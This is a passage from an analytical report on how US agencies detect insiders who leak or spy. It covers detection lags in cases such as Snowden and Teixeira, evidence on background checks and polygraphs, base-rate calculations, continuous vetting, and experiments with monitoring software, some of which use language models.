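The table lists these cases with the three main ones, ordered from the shortest detection lag to the longest. Where the date of identification is not public, the table uses the date of arrest or indictment.

| Person | First known removal or leak | Identified | Detection lag | Trigger | Taken by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laatsch | April 2025 | Before the first removal | None | Outside tip, then sting | About 30 documents, all given to the FBI |
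| Winner | 9 May 2017 | 3 June 2017 | 25 days | Publication (the outlet's enquiry) | One report |
| Perez-Lugones (alleged) | 28 October 2025 | By 6 January 2026 | 10 weeks | Probably publication | Material for five articles |
| Manning | January 2010 | 25 May 2010 | About 4 months | Outside tip | Hundreds of thousands of documents |
| Rahman | 2024, before October | By 7 November 2024 | Months, but 3 weeks for the documents posted online | Probably publication | At least 15 documents |
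| Brinksman (alleged) | March 2026 | By 23 October 2026 | Up to 7 months | Probably publication | Contents of five reports |
| Snowden | July 2012 | 5 June 2013 | Nearly 11 months | Publication; his employer reported him missing the same day | About 1.5 million documents (disputed) |
| Schulte | Spring 2016 | Charged June 2018 | About a year until the CIA noticed the loss | Publication | 180 gigabytes to 34 terabytes |
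| Teixeira | January 2022 | 13 April 2023 | About 15 months | Publication | Hundreds of documents |
| Lemma | 2021 | By August 2023 | About 2 years | Internal review after another leak | Dozens of documents |
| Martin | 1990s | August 2016 | About 20 years | Outside tip | At least 50 terabytes |

Publication of the leaked material prompted the investigation in four of the eleven cases and probably in three more. Outside tips prompted another three. The table lists no case that began with a log alert or a colleague's report, although colleagues had questioned both Snowden and Teixeira.

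The public accounts of what triggered these investigations may be incomplete. Agencies have reasons to keep quiet about how they find suspects, and an alert could have played an undisclosed part in the Rahman or Perez-Lugones case. The first explanation of how the NSA found Martin stood for more than two years before Politico's sources contradicted it.

### Do fewer readers mean a faster arrest?

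Each lag can be split into the time before anyone knew of a leak and the time from then until investigators had a suspect. These were 21 days and four days for Winner, and nearly 15 months and one week for Teixeira. Rahman's October documents appeared online within a day, and the indictment followed 20 days later. Most of the long lags come from the first stage, when nobody was searching the logs because nobody knew there had been a leak.

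In the second stage, a short list of readers ought to help, because the NSA could examine six desk computers in a day or two, while 600 would have taken far longer. If that is right, enforcing need to know leaves fewer suspects after a leak, as well as limiting what each person can take.

The cases support this only weakly. Teixeira's documents were on a network with many readers, yet the FBI found him in a week, with help from Discord's records. Investigators did not start following Perez-Lugones until 67 days after the first article, even though his employer could retrieve his printouts. They may have suspected him for weeks before that, and the number of other people who had opened that report is not public.

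Winner also made the investigation easier by contacting the outlet from her work computer. And a document with few authorised readers is often very sensitive, so the agency may put more people on the investigation. Separating these effects would require the number of readers and the time taken for a large set of similar leaks, including unsolved ones. Agencies may have those figures, but eleven court cases don't provide them.

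### The leakers who are missing

Court records cover only leakers who were caught, which biases them in several ways. The CIA's task force described one. If a hostile state had received the hacking tools and kept them secret, it wrote, "we might still be unaware of the loss". It added that the same would be true of the vast majority of data on the agency's separate networks. People who leak to the press reveal that a leak exists, while whoever receives secrets from a competent spy has every reason to hide it. Publication is therefore bound to look like the most common way leaks are discovered, and the cases probably include too few spies.

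The lags are probably too short as well. Suppose ten people began stealing secrets in 2020, and investigators will catch five within a year and the other five after twenty years. A table made in 2026 would include only the first five and show an average lag of under a year, when the true average is over ten years. Martin's case shows that lags of decades occur, but it is impossible to tell from court records whether his case was unusual or whether others like him haven't been caught because they didn't send odd messages to a security company, as he did.

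Other omissions make the controls look worse than they are. Some people must have considered leaking and decided against it because they knew the system recorded what they printed. Others may have set off an alert with their first unusual search, been questioned by a security officer and lost their access before taking anything that would justify prosecution. Agencies would usually handle such cases as personnel matters, so the absence of log alerts from the table is weak evidence that alerts don't work. It is better evidence that they failed in the listed cases, several of which went on for months on networks where somebody could have checked.

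## What background checks can predict

Everyone in the table above had passed a background check, but the table alone doesn't show how well the checks work, because it leaves out everyone who failed one. Some researchers have collected cases of people who betrayed secrets and looked for what they had in common. Others have tested screening methods, especially the polygraph, on people they knew to be lying or telling the truth.

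### Who the known spies were

The Defense Department founded a research centre, PERSEREC, in 1986, after John Walker, a Navy radioman, turned out to have been spying for 20 years. *Americans Who Spied Against Their Country Since World War II* (Wood and Wiskoff, 1992) was the centre's first published analysis and covered 117 cases. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) extended the collection to 209. Most of these people passed secrets to foreign governments, but the collection also includes Manning, Snowden and several others who leaked to the press. Herbig worked mainly from published accounts, such as news reports and biographies.

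Herbig could establish the clearance status of 200 people. When their espionage began, 138 of them held a clearance and 62 did not. But at least 12 of the 62 had held one earlier. Ten of these passed on secrets they remembered, and two tried to sell documents they had kept. So about three-quarters of the 200 had passed vetting at some point. Another 21 relied on an accomplice who had access.

The share without a clearance rose from 18% among those who began before 1980 to 43% among those who began after 1989. This is poor evidence that vetting improved, because prosecutors had started to treat more kinds of offence as espionage. People can commit some of these, such as breaking export controls or acting as an unregistered foreign agent, without seeing a classified document.

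Whether an applicant already intends to spy matters a great deal for a background check. Herbig's figures show when the espionage began, not when people decided to spy, so they give only an upper limit on how many formed the intent after the government cleared them.

Some insiders clearly intended to spy before they had access to the secrets they planned to pass on. Cuban intelligence recruited Ana Montes through a fellow student in the mid-1980s and trained her in Cuba in 1985. She later became the Defense Intelligence Agency's top official on Cuba, and reported to Havana for 17 years. Edward Buchanan, an Air Force trainee, offered to sell secrets to East Germany and the Soviet Union in 1985. He had no secrets yet, but planned to start spying as soon as his clearance came through.

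Others seem to have decided to spy much later. Harold Nicholson had worked for the CIA since the 1980s when he began selling secrets to Russia in 1994, and he blamed a costly divorce. Benjamin Bishop was a 59-year-old contractor and retired Army officer when he met a Chinese graduate student, became her lover and started taking classified documents home to answer her questions. Half of those who began spying after 1989 were 40 or older, so many had probably held clearances for years. A thorough check might find a secret trip to Cuba that someone has already taken, but it can't find a love affair that begins after the check.

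### From predisposition to act

In *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks*, published in a CIA journal in 2015, Shaw and Sellers arrange what such cases have in common into a sequence they call the critical path. It starts with a predisposition, such as a psychiatric disorder, trouble getting on with others, a history of breaking rules or contact with a hostile group. The person then comes under stress at home or at work and begins to behave in ways that colleagues notice. The organisation ignores this behaviour or handles it badly, and eventually the person acts.

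Manning is one of their examples. They start with her contacts with hackers before she enlisted and note that she posted a YouTube video of the inside of a secure room. Her commanders' failure to deal with her outbursts in Iraq fits the fourth step.

An organisation can change that step most easily, although acting clumsily can be worse than doing nothing. Shaw and Sellers describe a company that dismissed its chief information officer for monitoring executives' messages. Several years later he launched hacking attacks on the company, and afterwards said its security staff had humiliated him. They also cite a study of sabotage against critical computer systems in which dismissed employees carried out more than 80% of the attacks. An agency that revokes a clearance therefore needs to close the person's accounts at the same time.

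In another study that Shaw and Sellers cite, 80% of people who attacked their organisations' computer systems had already come to attention for conduct such as lateness, arguments or security violations. But in a study of attacks on financial-sector information systems, other people knew something definite about the insider's plans in only 31% of cases. Most of those who knew were co-workers.

The CERT Division at Carnegie Mellon University has a larger collection, with more than a thousand insider cases. Most involve fraud, sabotage or theft of trade secrets at companies, so they are weak evidence of how well government clearances work.

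### Traits without a comparison group

Security staff and researchers have been developing the critical path for about 20 years, according to CREST's *Implications of the critical pathway to insider risk for current personnel security*. It appeals to them partly because it matches cases they have seen. But a description that fits most leakers may also fit many people who never leak.

Shaw and Sellers write that "Normal and well-adjusted people do not commit hostile insider acts." A set of cases that includes only offenders cannot establish this, because there is no one to compare them with. An investigator who searches anyone's life after an arrest is likely to find a quarrel, a bereavement or a debt. In one study they cite, 92% of insiders had at least one bad experience at work, such as a poor performance review, before giving secrets to a foreign government. If 90% of their colleagues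 also had one over the same years, the figure would be almost useless for picking out a spy.

Alcohol looks more promising. Shaw and Sellers cite a study of 24 convicted American spies, of whom 20 had difficulties with drink. Suppose that one in ten cleared people has such difficulties, and that 100 people in a workforce of a million are leakers. Checking for drinking problems would then flag about 83 leakers and 99,990 other people, so roughly one flagged person in 1,200 would be a leaker. That is eight times the rate in the whole workforce, but nobody could refuse 1,200 clearances to stop one leak. Nine of the 24 spies also reported drinking more while they were spying, so some of the drinking may have resulted from the espionage, in which case an earlier check would have missed it.

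Herbig's figures on men and women allow a rough comparison with people who did not spy. Of those who began spying after 1989, 61 were men and six were women, which makes men look about ten times as likely to spy. But Herbig points out that men held four times as many of the government and military jobs with access to secrets. Adjusting for that lowers the ratio to about 2.5. This is still approximate, because many of the 67 had no clearance.

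Shaw and Sellers acknowledge that only a small minority of people with the predispositions ever act. To find out how much each trait raises the risk, researchers would have to compare leakers with colleagues of the same age, job and clearance level who did not leak. Agencies have files on both groups. The comparison would be crude because some of the colleagues might be undiscovered leakers, but there would be too few of them to make much difference.

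### What a polygraph result is worth

A polygraph records bodily responses such as heart rate while an examiner asks questions, on the theory that lying changes them. The National Research Council, the American government's main scientific advisory body, reviewed the evidence in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003). The review's accuracy index is the chance that a randomly chosen liar will produce a more suspicious result than a randomly chosen truthful person. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect test 1.

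Across 52 sets of laboratory data on polygraph tests, the median accuracy index was 0.86, which is far better than chance. But the National Research Council called the evidence overall "scanty and scientifically weak". Most of the studies asked people about a specific event, such as a staged theft. An examiner screening employees doesn't know whether anything has happened, so the questions have to be vague, and an honest person may feel uneasy about some minor lapse. Screening is therefore probably less accurate than the laboratory tests.

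The council illustrated the consequences with an imaginary workforce of 10,000 people, 10 of them spies. It assumed an index of 0.90, slightly better than the laboratory median. Examiners must still decide how suspicious a result has to be before somebody fails, and the council calculated the outcomes for two thresholds.

| Threshold chosen to | Spies who fail | Innocent people who fail | Spies who pass | Share of failures who are spies |
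|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catch most spies | 8 | 1,598 | 2 | 0.5% |
| Fail few innocent people | 2 | 39 | 8 | 4.9% |

With the first threshold, the agency would have to investigate 1,606 people to find eight of the ten spies. With the second, it would have to investigate only 41 people, but eight of the spies would pass the test and keep their jobs.

An employee who passes the test is less likely to be a spy, though perhaps by a smaller margin than the people who rely on it suppose. Before the test, one employee in 1,000 is a spy. Among those who pass, about one in 4,200 is a spy at the first threshold and about one in 1,250 at the second, which is hardly better than no test.

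Polygraphs do sometimes catch people. According to Herbig, Nicholson did not pass a routine polygraph in October 1995, 16 months after he began selling secrets to Russia. The result prompted the investigation that led to his arrest a year later. But Montes's Cuban trainers gave her practice polygraphs so that she would not give herself away. Snowden's passes were not necessarily mistakes, since he may have had nothing to hide when he took at least the first test.

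The council concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough for agencies to rely on when screening employees. The Energy Department, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, later narrowed its programme from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. At the false-positive rate in the council's first example, fewer than 400 innocent people would then fail, down from about 3,200. Concentrating on the most sensitive posts makes sense if spies are more common there or could do more harm.

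Later research could validate screening on real employees only if researchers knew which of them were spies. A spy who passes and is never caught is recorded as an honest employee, which makes the test look more accurate than it is. More laboratory studies cannot fix this, because volunteers who lie about a staged theft, though easy to identify, have much less to lose than spies and have not been trained to beat the test.

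### 80 leakers and 9,999 others

The same difficulty affects every check for something rare. Let *p* be the base rate, meaning the share of people who are or will become leakers. Let *s* be the share of leakers whom the check flags, and *f* the share of innocent people whom it flags by mistake. The share of flagged people who are real leakers is then

*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

If 100 out of a million cleared people were leakers, a check that caught 80% of leakers and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else would flag 80 leakers and 9,999 other people. Only about one in 126 of the people flagged would be a leaker, and the check would miss the other 20 leakers.

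This imaginary check is far better than any that researchers have shown to exist. In the council's example, a polygraph that caught the same 80% of spies wrongly failed 16% of innocent people. At that rate, the 80 leakers would be among about 160,000 people who failed the check.

The assumption of 100 leakers in a million may also be too high. Herbig's 138 spies and leakers with clearances began spying or leaking over a span of 69 years, an average of two a year. Compared with the 4.2 million people who held clearances in 2019, that is about one in 2 million a year, or one in 100,000 over a 20-year career. The true rate must be higher, because court records and news reports miss leakers who were never caught. But if the rate were one in 100,000, the check would flag eight leakers and about 10,000 innocent people in every million.

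Instead of refusing everyone it flagged, the agency could put all 10,079 people through a second check with the same accuracy. If the two checks made their mistakes independently, 64 leakers and 100 innocent people would be flagged twice, so a person flagged both times would have a 39% chance of being a leaker. In practice, the mistakes would overlap, because the debt or divorce that made an innocent person look suspicious the first time would probably do so again.

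The main problem with following up the flags is that someone who will decide to leak in three years has nothing to confess now, and may look exactly like the 9,999 flagged people who won't leak. Cost is a weaker objection. At the $5,410 that DCSA charged in 2023 for the usual Top Secret investigation, investigating all 10,079 people would cost about $55 million, or roughly $680,000 for each leaker among them. Manning, Snowden and Teixeira each did damage that the government would have paid much more to avoid.

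### The chance of at least one leaker

Vetting can reduce the risk from each person considerably and still leave a large group with a substantial risk. Suppose that each person has a probability *q* of leaking at some point while they have access. The probability that one person does not leak is 1 − *q*. If people's decisions are independent, the probability that none of *n* people leaks is (1 − *q*) multiplied by itself *n* times, so the probability of at least one leaker is

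1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*.

For 5,000 people and a *q* of one in 10,000, this comes to about 39%. If vetting removes four-fifths of the risk, *q* falls to one in 50,000 and the probability falls to about 10%. But with 50,000 people at the lower risk, the probability would be 63%. Among the nearly 1.4 million people who held Top Secret clearances in 2019, the same rate would give an average of 28 leakers, and at least one would be practically certain.

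Four-fifths is a generous assumption, because a check can remove only leakers who show some sign at the time. If half of leakers develop their reasons for leaking after they are cleared, and the check stops 80% of the other half, vetting removes 40% of the risk. The probability for 5,000 people is then about 26%.

Cutting the number of people with access has almost the same effect as better vetting. Reducing access from 5,000 people to 1,000 also lowers the probability of a leak from 39% to about 10%, without anyone having to predict who will leak. It may have greater drawbacks, since the other 4,000 people presumably had some use for the material.

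The independence assumption is not quite right. Family and friends can draw each other in. Walker ran a ring of spies, and Nicholson recruited his son while in prison himself. Family or friends had brought in 40% of the recruits in Herbig's post-1989 group. If the average number of leakers stays the same, clustering makes a given workplace less likely to have any, but makes a workplace that has a leaker more likely to have several. Events can also change *q* for everyone at once. If many of a secret programme's staff come to think it is illegal, *q* could rise well above the figure that a study of past employees would suggest.

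The estimate of *q* matters more than any of this. If *q* is one in 100,000, the career-long rate implied by the known cases, the probability for 5,000 people would be only 5%, even if vetting didn't reduce it further. Nobody has a good enough estimate of the undetected cases to choose between the two figures.

### Continuous vetting

Continuous vetting is meant to catch changes in people's circumstances after they are cleared. An automated check can find an arrest quickly, whereas the old reinvestigations could leave one unnoticed for most of a decade. In February 2026, DCSA extended its use of Rap Back, an FBI service that reports new arrests of enrolled people, from a pilot group to contractors in general (DCSA, 2026).

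About 4.18 million people were under continuous vetting in the 2025 fiscal year, according to DCSA's *Personnel Vetting* (2025). The Government Accountability Office's *Federal Workforce* (2025) reports that all staff in national security posts are enrolled. Most of those not enrolled are in other positions of trust. By June 2026, the programme covered 78% of the vetted workforce, the Performance Accountability Council reported.

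The number of alerts has grown along with enrolment. In *Personnel Vetting*, Czyz (2026) told a House subcommittee on behalf of the GAO that alerts needing review had risen from about 30,000 a quarter in fiscal year 2023 to more than 100,000 in the spring of 2025. Some alerts repeat what the person or a third party had already reported. *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS*, a post on a job board's blog, reports about 1.13 new and actionable alerts per 100 enrolled people in the last quarter of 2025 and says the volume had begun to fall.

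At that rate, an organisation with 5,000 cleared people would receive about 57 such alerts a quarter. If one person in 10,000 is a leaker, as assumed earlier, the organisation would more likely than not have none. Most of the alerts would be about something other than leaking, though many would still be useful, because a serious debt or a violent arrest can be reason enough to act. The official statistics give the number of alerts but not the number of leaks prevented or spies found, so they cannot show how much continuous vetting has reduced leaking.

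An alert also has no effect until somebody resolves it. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) shows that the number of alerts awaiting investigation tripled from 9,000 to 27,000 between April and June 2026. In the same quarter, the council rated the government's progress on managing personnel risk as "Poor", citing delays to improvements in continuous vetting.

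Contractors have complained that nobody gives them a reliable date for resolving an alert. ClearanceJobs reported that some people with open cases were still working in trusted positions, while an open case could stop someone from moving to a new contract. Delays can therefore leave a risky person with access for months or cause an innocent person to lose work. DCSA said it had trouble reaching some people because they had changed employers.

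*Dozens of federal immigration employees stayed in sensitive positions despite security concerns* (Newhouse, 2026) reported that the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general had found these employees still in their posts. The department called it "simply incorrect" to suggest that they had spent years in national security positions without appropriate vetting.

Much of the delay comes from the computer system that is supposed to run the process. The Defense Department began building it in 2016 and expected to finish in 2019. Czyz testified that the target was now the end of fiscal year 2027. By the end of fiscal year 2024, the department had spent $2.4 billion on this system and the older ones it is meant to replace, and it expected to spend another $2.2 billion by 2031. The wider vetting reform has slipped by two years, to 2028. A third of the agencies the GAO surveyed said the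 delays had disrupted continuous vetting.

Outsiders also have trouble judging how well the wider clearance process works, because the records are poor. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence oversees the process using data from agencies. According to Czyz, the GAO reported in December 2025 that more than 60% of the data it had reviewed from fiscal year 2024 were inaccurate or incomplete. In July 2026 the GAO (2026) still counted personnel vetting among the areas where it wanted the Director of National Intelligence to act first.

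Faster computers would shorten the delay between an arrest and an alert, but would not change what the checks can detect. Bishop's relationship, for example, would not have appeared in any arrest or credit record. He was supposed to report it himself, but he disguised it by giving his lover a man's name on the form.

### What vetting does achieve

Low predictive power is a poor reason to stop vetting people, because some applicants are obvious risks, such as those hiding large debts or a tie to a foreign intelligence service. An agency loses little by refusing them, and the adjudicator doesn't have to calculate how likely they are to leak. The base-rate problem is worst when an agency searches for a few leakers among many ordinary people with ordinary troubles.

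Even a serious warning sign is open to interpretation. In 1955 police arrested John Walker for burgling a petrol station, and the judge let him choose between jail and the armed forces. He joined the Navy and was spying on it about ten years later. A modern check would probably find the burglary, but an adjudicator might well decide that a young man's offence was too old to matter, and such decisions are usually right.

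Vetting probably also prevents some leaks by discouraging people from applying. Someone who knows that an investigator will interview their neighbours and examine their bank records may look for another job. A foreign intelligence service has to find recruits with clean histories or train them to lie consistently for years. Chinese intelligence tried to place an American, Glenn Shriver, inside the CIA, but he never got in, and a court sentenced him to four years in prison. Nobody has a count of the people who decided not to apply, and collections of leak cases leave them out, so any estimate of this effect would be a guess.

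The National Research Council similarly acknowledged that an inaccurate polygraph test may still deter people who believe in it, or persuade them to admit something during the interview. This benefit depends partly on the public overestimating the test. The council warned that officials may come to overestimate it too, and relax other precautions because everyone has passed.

Background-check paperwork also helps prosecutors. Applicants sign their answers, and cleared people sign nondisclosure agreements and report their foreign contacts. Neither Manning nor Teixeira could plausibly claim in court that nobody had explained the rules. A false answer on a form can itself be a crime, and it is often much easier to prove than espionage, because an espionage trial may require the government to discuss the stolen secrets in open court.

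## How well monitoring detects insiders

Court cases are a poor test of monitoring software because they leave out insiders whom an alert stopped early. In an experiment, researchers plant the insiders, so they know how many the software should find.

### Building a baseline

Most of these experiments use anomaly detection. The software counts each person's daily computer activity, such as the number of pages they print, machines they log in to and files they copy to removable drives. It uses several weeks of counts to calculate a baseline, a statistical description of normal activity. It then scores each new day by how far the counts depart from the baseline.

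Monitoring systems can compare a person's activity with their own past, with everyone else's on the same day, or with that of colleagues in similar jobs. Suppose an analyst who usually copies two or three files a day to a memory stick copies 60 one day, which is extreme for her. If her whole team is moving to a new office that day, her colleagues' counts will be high too, and comparing her with them correctly lowers her score. The same comparison would also lower the score of a thief in a job like Snowden's, where everybody copies a lot.

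The software then ranks the scores, and security analysts investigate from the top of the list, so what the organisation finds depends on how far down they have time to go.

### Planted thieves in a real company

DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, funded a project called PRODIGAL to reduce the number of anomalies analysts had to review. *Sifting through petabytes* (2011), a press article about the project, described analysts facing "tens of thousands" of logged anomalies a day. The team aimed to give them the five most serious.

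An unnamed company supplied computer records from about 5,500 employees. Commercial monitoring software had logged their emails, instant messages, files, printing and web browsing, recording about 1,000 actions per person per day. Each month, a separate team led by the CERT Division chose some real employees and added invented misconduct, based on past insider cases, to their records. The researchers learned which employees' records had been altered only after submitting their rankings.

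*Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database of Computer Usage Activity*, by Senator, Goldberg and colleagues, reported the first two months' results in 2013. The planted misconduct involved 13 employees in September 2012 and six in October. Some rankings listed each person's activity over a whole month, while others listed user-days (one person's activity on one day). In October, 44 user-days contained planted activity.

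The study's best-known figure is an accuracy index of 0.979 for one detector in October. As with the polygraph's index, this means that a randomly chosen planted user-day had a 97.9% chance of ranking above a randomly chosen ordinary one. Even so, an analyst would have had to read far down that detector's list to find most of the planted days.

| User-days read in the month | Per working day | Planted user-days found, out of 44 |
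|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 2 |
| 100 | 4 | 2 |
| 500 | 22 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 43 | 11 |
| 5,000 | 217 | 37 |

October's six employees formed two groups of three, each stealing designs to start a rival company. In *Detecting Unknown Insider Threat Scenarios*, Young, Memory and colleagues reported that the best detector ranked about 150,000 user-days and placed one group's highest-ranked planted day 13th and the other's 17th. An analyst who read only the top 20 would have had a lead on both groups, provided they recognised those two days as worse than the ordinary ones around them.

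This result overstates how well the detectors would work in practice, because the best one changed from month to month and the researchers could identify it only by knowing which cases were planted. They therefore also combined the detectors into a single ranking without using that knowledge. Goldberg, Young and colleagues tested this ranking in *Insider Threat Detection in PRODIGAL* over 16 months, with 54 planted cases of 28 kinds. Its monthly accuracy index ranged from 0.75 to 0.93, usually close to that of the best single detector.

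The CERT team named two of its scenarios "Manning Up" and "Snowed In", presumably after the leakers. The combined ranking scored between 0.86 and 0.93 on the four planted cases of "Snowed In". At 0.93, in a month of 150,000 user-days, about 10,000 ordinary user-days rank above an average day of planted misconduct, although the thief's most unusual day may rank much higher.

Watching for a few obvious signs would have worked less well. When Senator and colleagues removed 29 measurements that varied little across the company, one detector's index fell from 0.970 to 0.793. Some planted insiders stood out only through combinations of measurements that each looked ordinary.

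The experiment could not establish the true rate of false alarms because the researchers treated everything the real employees did as innocent. That was probably right for nearly all of them, but a high-ranking day that was counted as ordinary might have included a real theft. Loading and scoring one month of real records also took up to 19 days, so a thief could have left before anyone saw the ranking. The team later set up a version that ran every week.

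### Ten investigations a day at Google

Google has used a detector called Facade on its own staff since 2018. The paper *Facade* (Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues, 2024) describes how the detector estimates whether an employee would be expected to open a given file. It represents each employee by their role, team, projects and meetings, and each file by the people who have opened it before. The developers trained it to place employees close to the files they normally use, so a large distance between an employee and a file produces a high score. Because they had few known insiders, they trained it on ordinary records and artificial mismatches between people and files.

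Facade can flag access to a single document, whereas a system that counts files mainly detects bulk copying. A detector like Facade might have flagged Winner printing one report, or a repair technician reading about Ukraine.

Facade's developers tested it at Google, which has more than 100,000 employees, by mixing simulated attacks with the company's real activity, tens of billions of actions a year. They set themselves a limit of ten investigations a day. For single actions, they reported a false-positive rate as low as 0.0003%, which would still produce about 80 false alarms a day from ten billion actions a year. Grouping each person's suspicious actions together brought the rate below 0.01% of users a day, or fewer than ten people in a workforce of 100,000.

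This is much better evidence than most because the software monitored real employees. Kantchelian and colleagues write that it uncovered several previously unsuspected malicious events within weeks. They also acknowledge that keeping false alarms so low means missing more insiders.

Facade relies on insiders behaving differently from colleagues with the same role and access, so a spy who takes only files on their own subject might look normal. The software also discards an alert when several people with similar co-workers open similar files at about the same time, because they probably share a work task. In a unit like Teixeira's, which sent its technicians to intelligence briefings, several technicians might have looked up the same subject afterwards, and the filter could have discarded an alert about the one who was leaking.

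### Why invented offices are easier

Most researchers cannot use a company's private logs, so many test their detectors on a data set that CERT created. CERT used a program to generate imaginary employees' routine activity by random sampling, and added insiders who steal or sabotage. Kantchelian and colleagues argue that real employees are much more varied and unpredictable, so a detector will raise fewer false alarms on the CERT data than in an office.

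Many published detectors have false-positive rates of around 1% even on this easier data. The company in the PRODIGAL test had 5.5 million actions a day, so a detector that wrongly flagged 1% of them would produce 55,000 false alarms daily.

The planted insiders may be unrealistic too. *Chimera* (2025) criticises the CERT scenarios as artificial and often specific to one computer set-up. According to *OrgForge-IT* (2026), the data also lack records from login services, signs of files being gathered on a machine before they are taken, and cases where someone tricks an employee into helping. A detector can score well on the CERT data without being tested on these.

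Scores from different papers are also hard to compare. *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework Combining Multi-Agent Simulation, Layered SIEM Correlation* (2026) points out that researchers use different releases of the data and count different things. Suppose a single insider steals files on ten days and the software flags one of those days. It has found 100% of the insiders but only 10% of the days of theft.

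In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) ran the same detectors on CERT's data and on real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory. On the CERT data, software that compared people's activity with their usual behaviour found 89% of the insiders but raised 291 false alarms a day. Requiring several weak signals to add up before raising an alert reduced false alarms to between 1.5 and 5.4 a day, but also reduced the share of insiders found to 46% to 47%.

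The Los Alamos records cover about a billion events over 58 days, during which a test team acted as intruders. Legitimate users logged in to machines they had never used before so often that the software recorded something new 32,000 times a day. Even when allowed 100 false alarms a day, Canale's detectors produced only one alert that found the intruders, and its evidence covered 19 of the 169 cases.

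The comparison probably exaggerates the difference between invented and real offices, because the Los Alamos data contain only logins, not file or printing activity, and the test team imitated outsiders who had stolen accounts. Even so, an agency deciding whether to buy a detector should give little weight to its score on the CERT data.

### Detectors built on language models

A language model can read an alert together with the events behind it and judge whether there is an innocent explanation, which is much of what a human analyst does. Canale tested this in a simulated technology company with 200 employees and 26 kinds of attack, including insiders misusing emergency privileges. As a filter, the model removed 90% of the false alarms it saw but also dismissed 31% to 44% of the attacks.

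Canale then used fixed rules to send the most serious alerts straight to analysts, and used Google's Gemini 4 to assess only the rest. This system found 61% of the attacks with 5.8 false alarms a day, and 57% when Canale repeated the test on new simulated data.

The system detected 88% of the familiar kinds of attack but only 17% of the kinds that Canale had held back while tuning its rules. This is a serious weakness for catching leakers, who often do something their agency did not anticipate. The simulation also made the system's task easier. It recorded every part of the company's network, and it contained dozens of attacks a day, so real attacks made up a much larger share of the analysts' queue than they would at any agency.

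*GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (2026) reports that customers at 208 organisations graded 1,088 alerts from Microsoft's language-model detector and judged 80.1% of them correct. Many of the incorrect alerts flagged innocent work by administrators that resembled an attack. But the detector looks for intrusions in general, which usually leave more traces than an employee reading a file they are allowed to open. The grades also don't measure how many attacks the detector missed.

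Better language models may help most with the final judgement. *OrgForge-IT* tested ten models on a new set of invented insider cases. They performed about equally at picking out what deserved a closer look, but their results fell into two distinct groups when they had to decide whether somebody was a threat. Some cases require noticing that something did not happen, such as a login with no work after it, which counting actions would not reveal.

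### From the 2011 order to Secure the Net

Monitoring can detect insiders only where an agency has installed it. After the Manning leaks, President Obama signed an executive order on protecting classified networks in October 2011, and the White House issued minimum standards for agencies' insider-threat programmes in November 2012. The standards include monitoring what users do on classified networks and training everyone with a clearance to recognise insider threats.

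According to Federal News Network's *How monitoring user activity on unclassified networks can help protect classified networks*, neither the order nor a 2014 Defense Department directive requires the same monitoring on unclassified networks as on classified ones. This gap may matter a great deal for leaks to the press, because leakers usually contact journalists from unclassified machines, as Winner did.

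Progress was uneven even on classified networks. GAO examined six parts of the Defense Department and found that all had begun to apply the minimum standards, but only three had developed a baseline of normal activity. The other three could still set fixed alerts, such as one for printing 200 pages, but without a baseline they could not judge whether a person's behaviour had changed.

The NSA started its own reforms, called Secure the Net, in June 2013. The programme had 40 initiatives to tighten controls on computers and data and to supervise staff more closely. The agency's director wanted all of them finished by June 2015, and that month the NSA told Congress it had completed 34.

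In 2016, the Department of Defense Inspector General checked seven of the NSA's 40 security initiatives, concentrating on privileged users. The NSA had fully or partly carried out four. For example, it had drawn up a new system of access levels for administrators and had begun requiring two people to enter its data centres together. But the auditors found unlocked server racks in the data centres at three of the four sites they visited.

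The other three initiatives had not achieved their purpose. Three years after a privileged user copied its files, the NSA had still not fully installed technology to monitor such users. It had also failed to reduce the number of privileged users or of data transfer agents, the staff allowed to move files with removable media.

The agency did not know how many privileged users or data transfer agents it had before the leaks. It no longer had the spreadsheet that listed its privileged users, and its list of data transfer agents was corrupted. After the leaks, it took privileged access away from some users and made them apply to get it back, then recorded the reduction as complete in July 2013. The auditors found that the number of privileged users rose steadily once people began to enrol again.

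In early 2014 the NSA also asked everyone who wanted to be a data transfer agent to apply. It compared the number of applications with its own unsupported estimate of how many agents there had been, and called the difference a reduction. The number of approved agents grew over the next 12 months.

The NSA replied that it had acted urgently and that no single measure could remove the risk. The Inspector General accepted that the agency had worked in an emergency but said it should have planned how to measure its progress. FCW's *Watchdog* (2017) reported the findings after the government declassified the audit. The findings are a good reason to distrust an agency's own count of the reforms it has finished, but they don't show that Secure the Net failed overall, because the auditors chose seven initiatives they considered especially risky and did not check the other 33.

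### Reforms since 2023

In April 2023, the month of Teixeira's arrest, the Defense Department began a 45-day review of how the military handles secrets. MeriTalk reported that the department then worked to improve its data security. The Air Force promised to better enforce need-to-know rules, which could stop a technician from opening intelligence files, but only if it changes the permissions on the network.

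The Energy Department set up its insider-threat programme in 2014. GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2023) found that seven required measures were still missing more than eight years later, although independent reviewers had made nearly 50 findings and recommendations. According to Defense One, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence had warned the department about four of the seven in March 2022, and monitoring on classified networks was among the continuing concerns.

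The programme's senior official worked in the security office, while the staff who analysed and responded to incidents belonged to the counterintelligence office, which reported separately to the Secretary of Energy. One part of the organisation could therefore have a warning that another part needed, as with Teixeira's squadron and the Air Force's insider-threat hub.

By May 2026, GAO had closed five of its seven recommendations. It closed four of the five because of a revised departmental order from December 2024, which put the analysts under the programme's senior official and defined contractors' duties in more detail. The department still had to finish a system for tracking reviewers' recommendations and to show what resources the programme needed. These are real improvements, but GAO was checking rules and responsibilities, so its findings don't show whether anyone reads the alerts.

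### Recording compared with blocking

Official inquiries into leaks have often recommended controls meant to block them, such as two-person control, but most experiments have tested software that records activity and raises alerts.

| Control | Main function | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|
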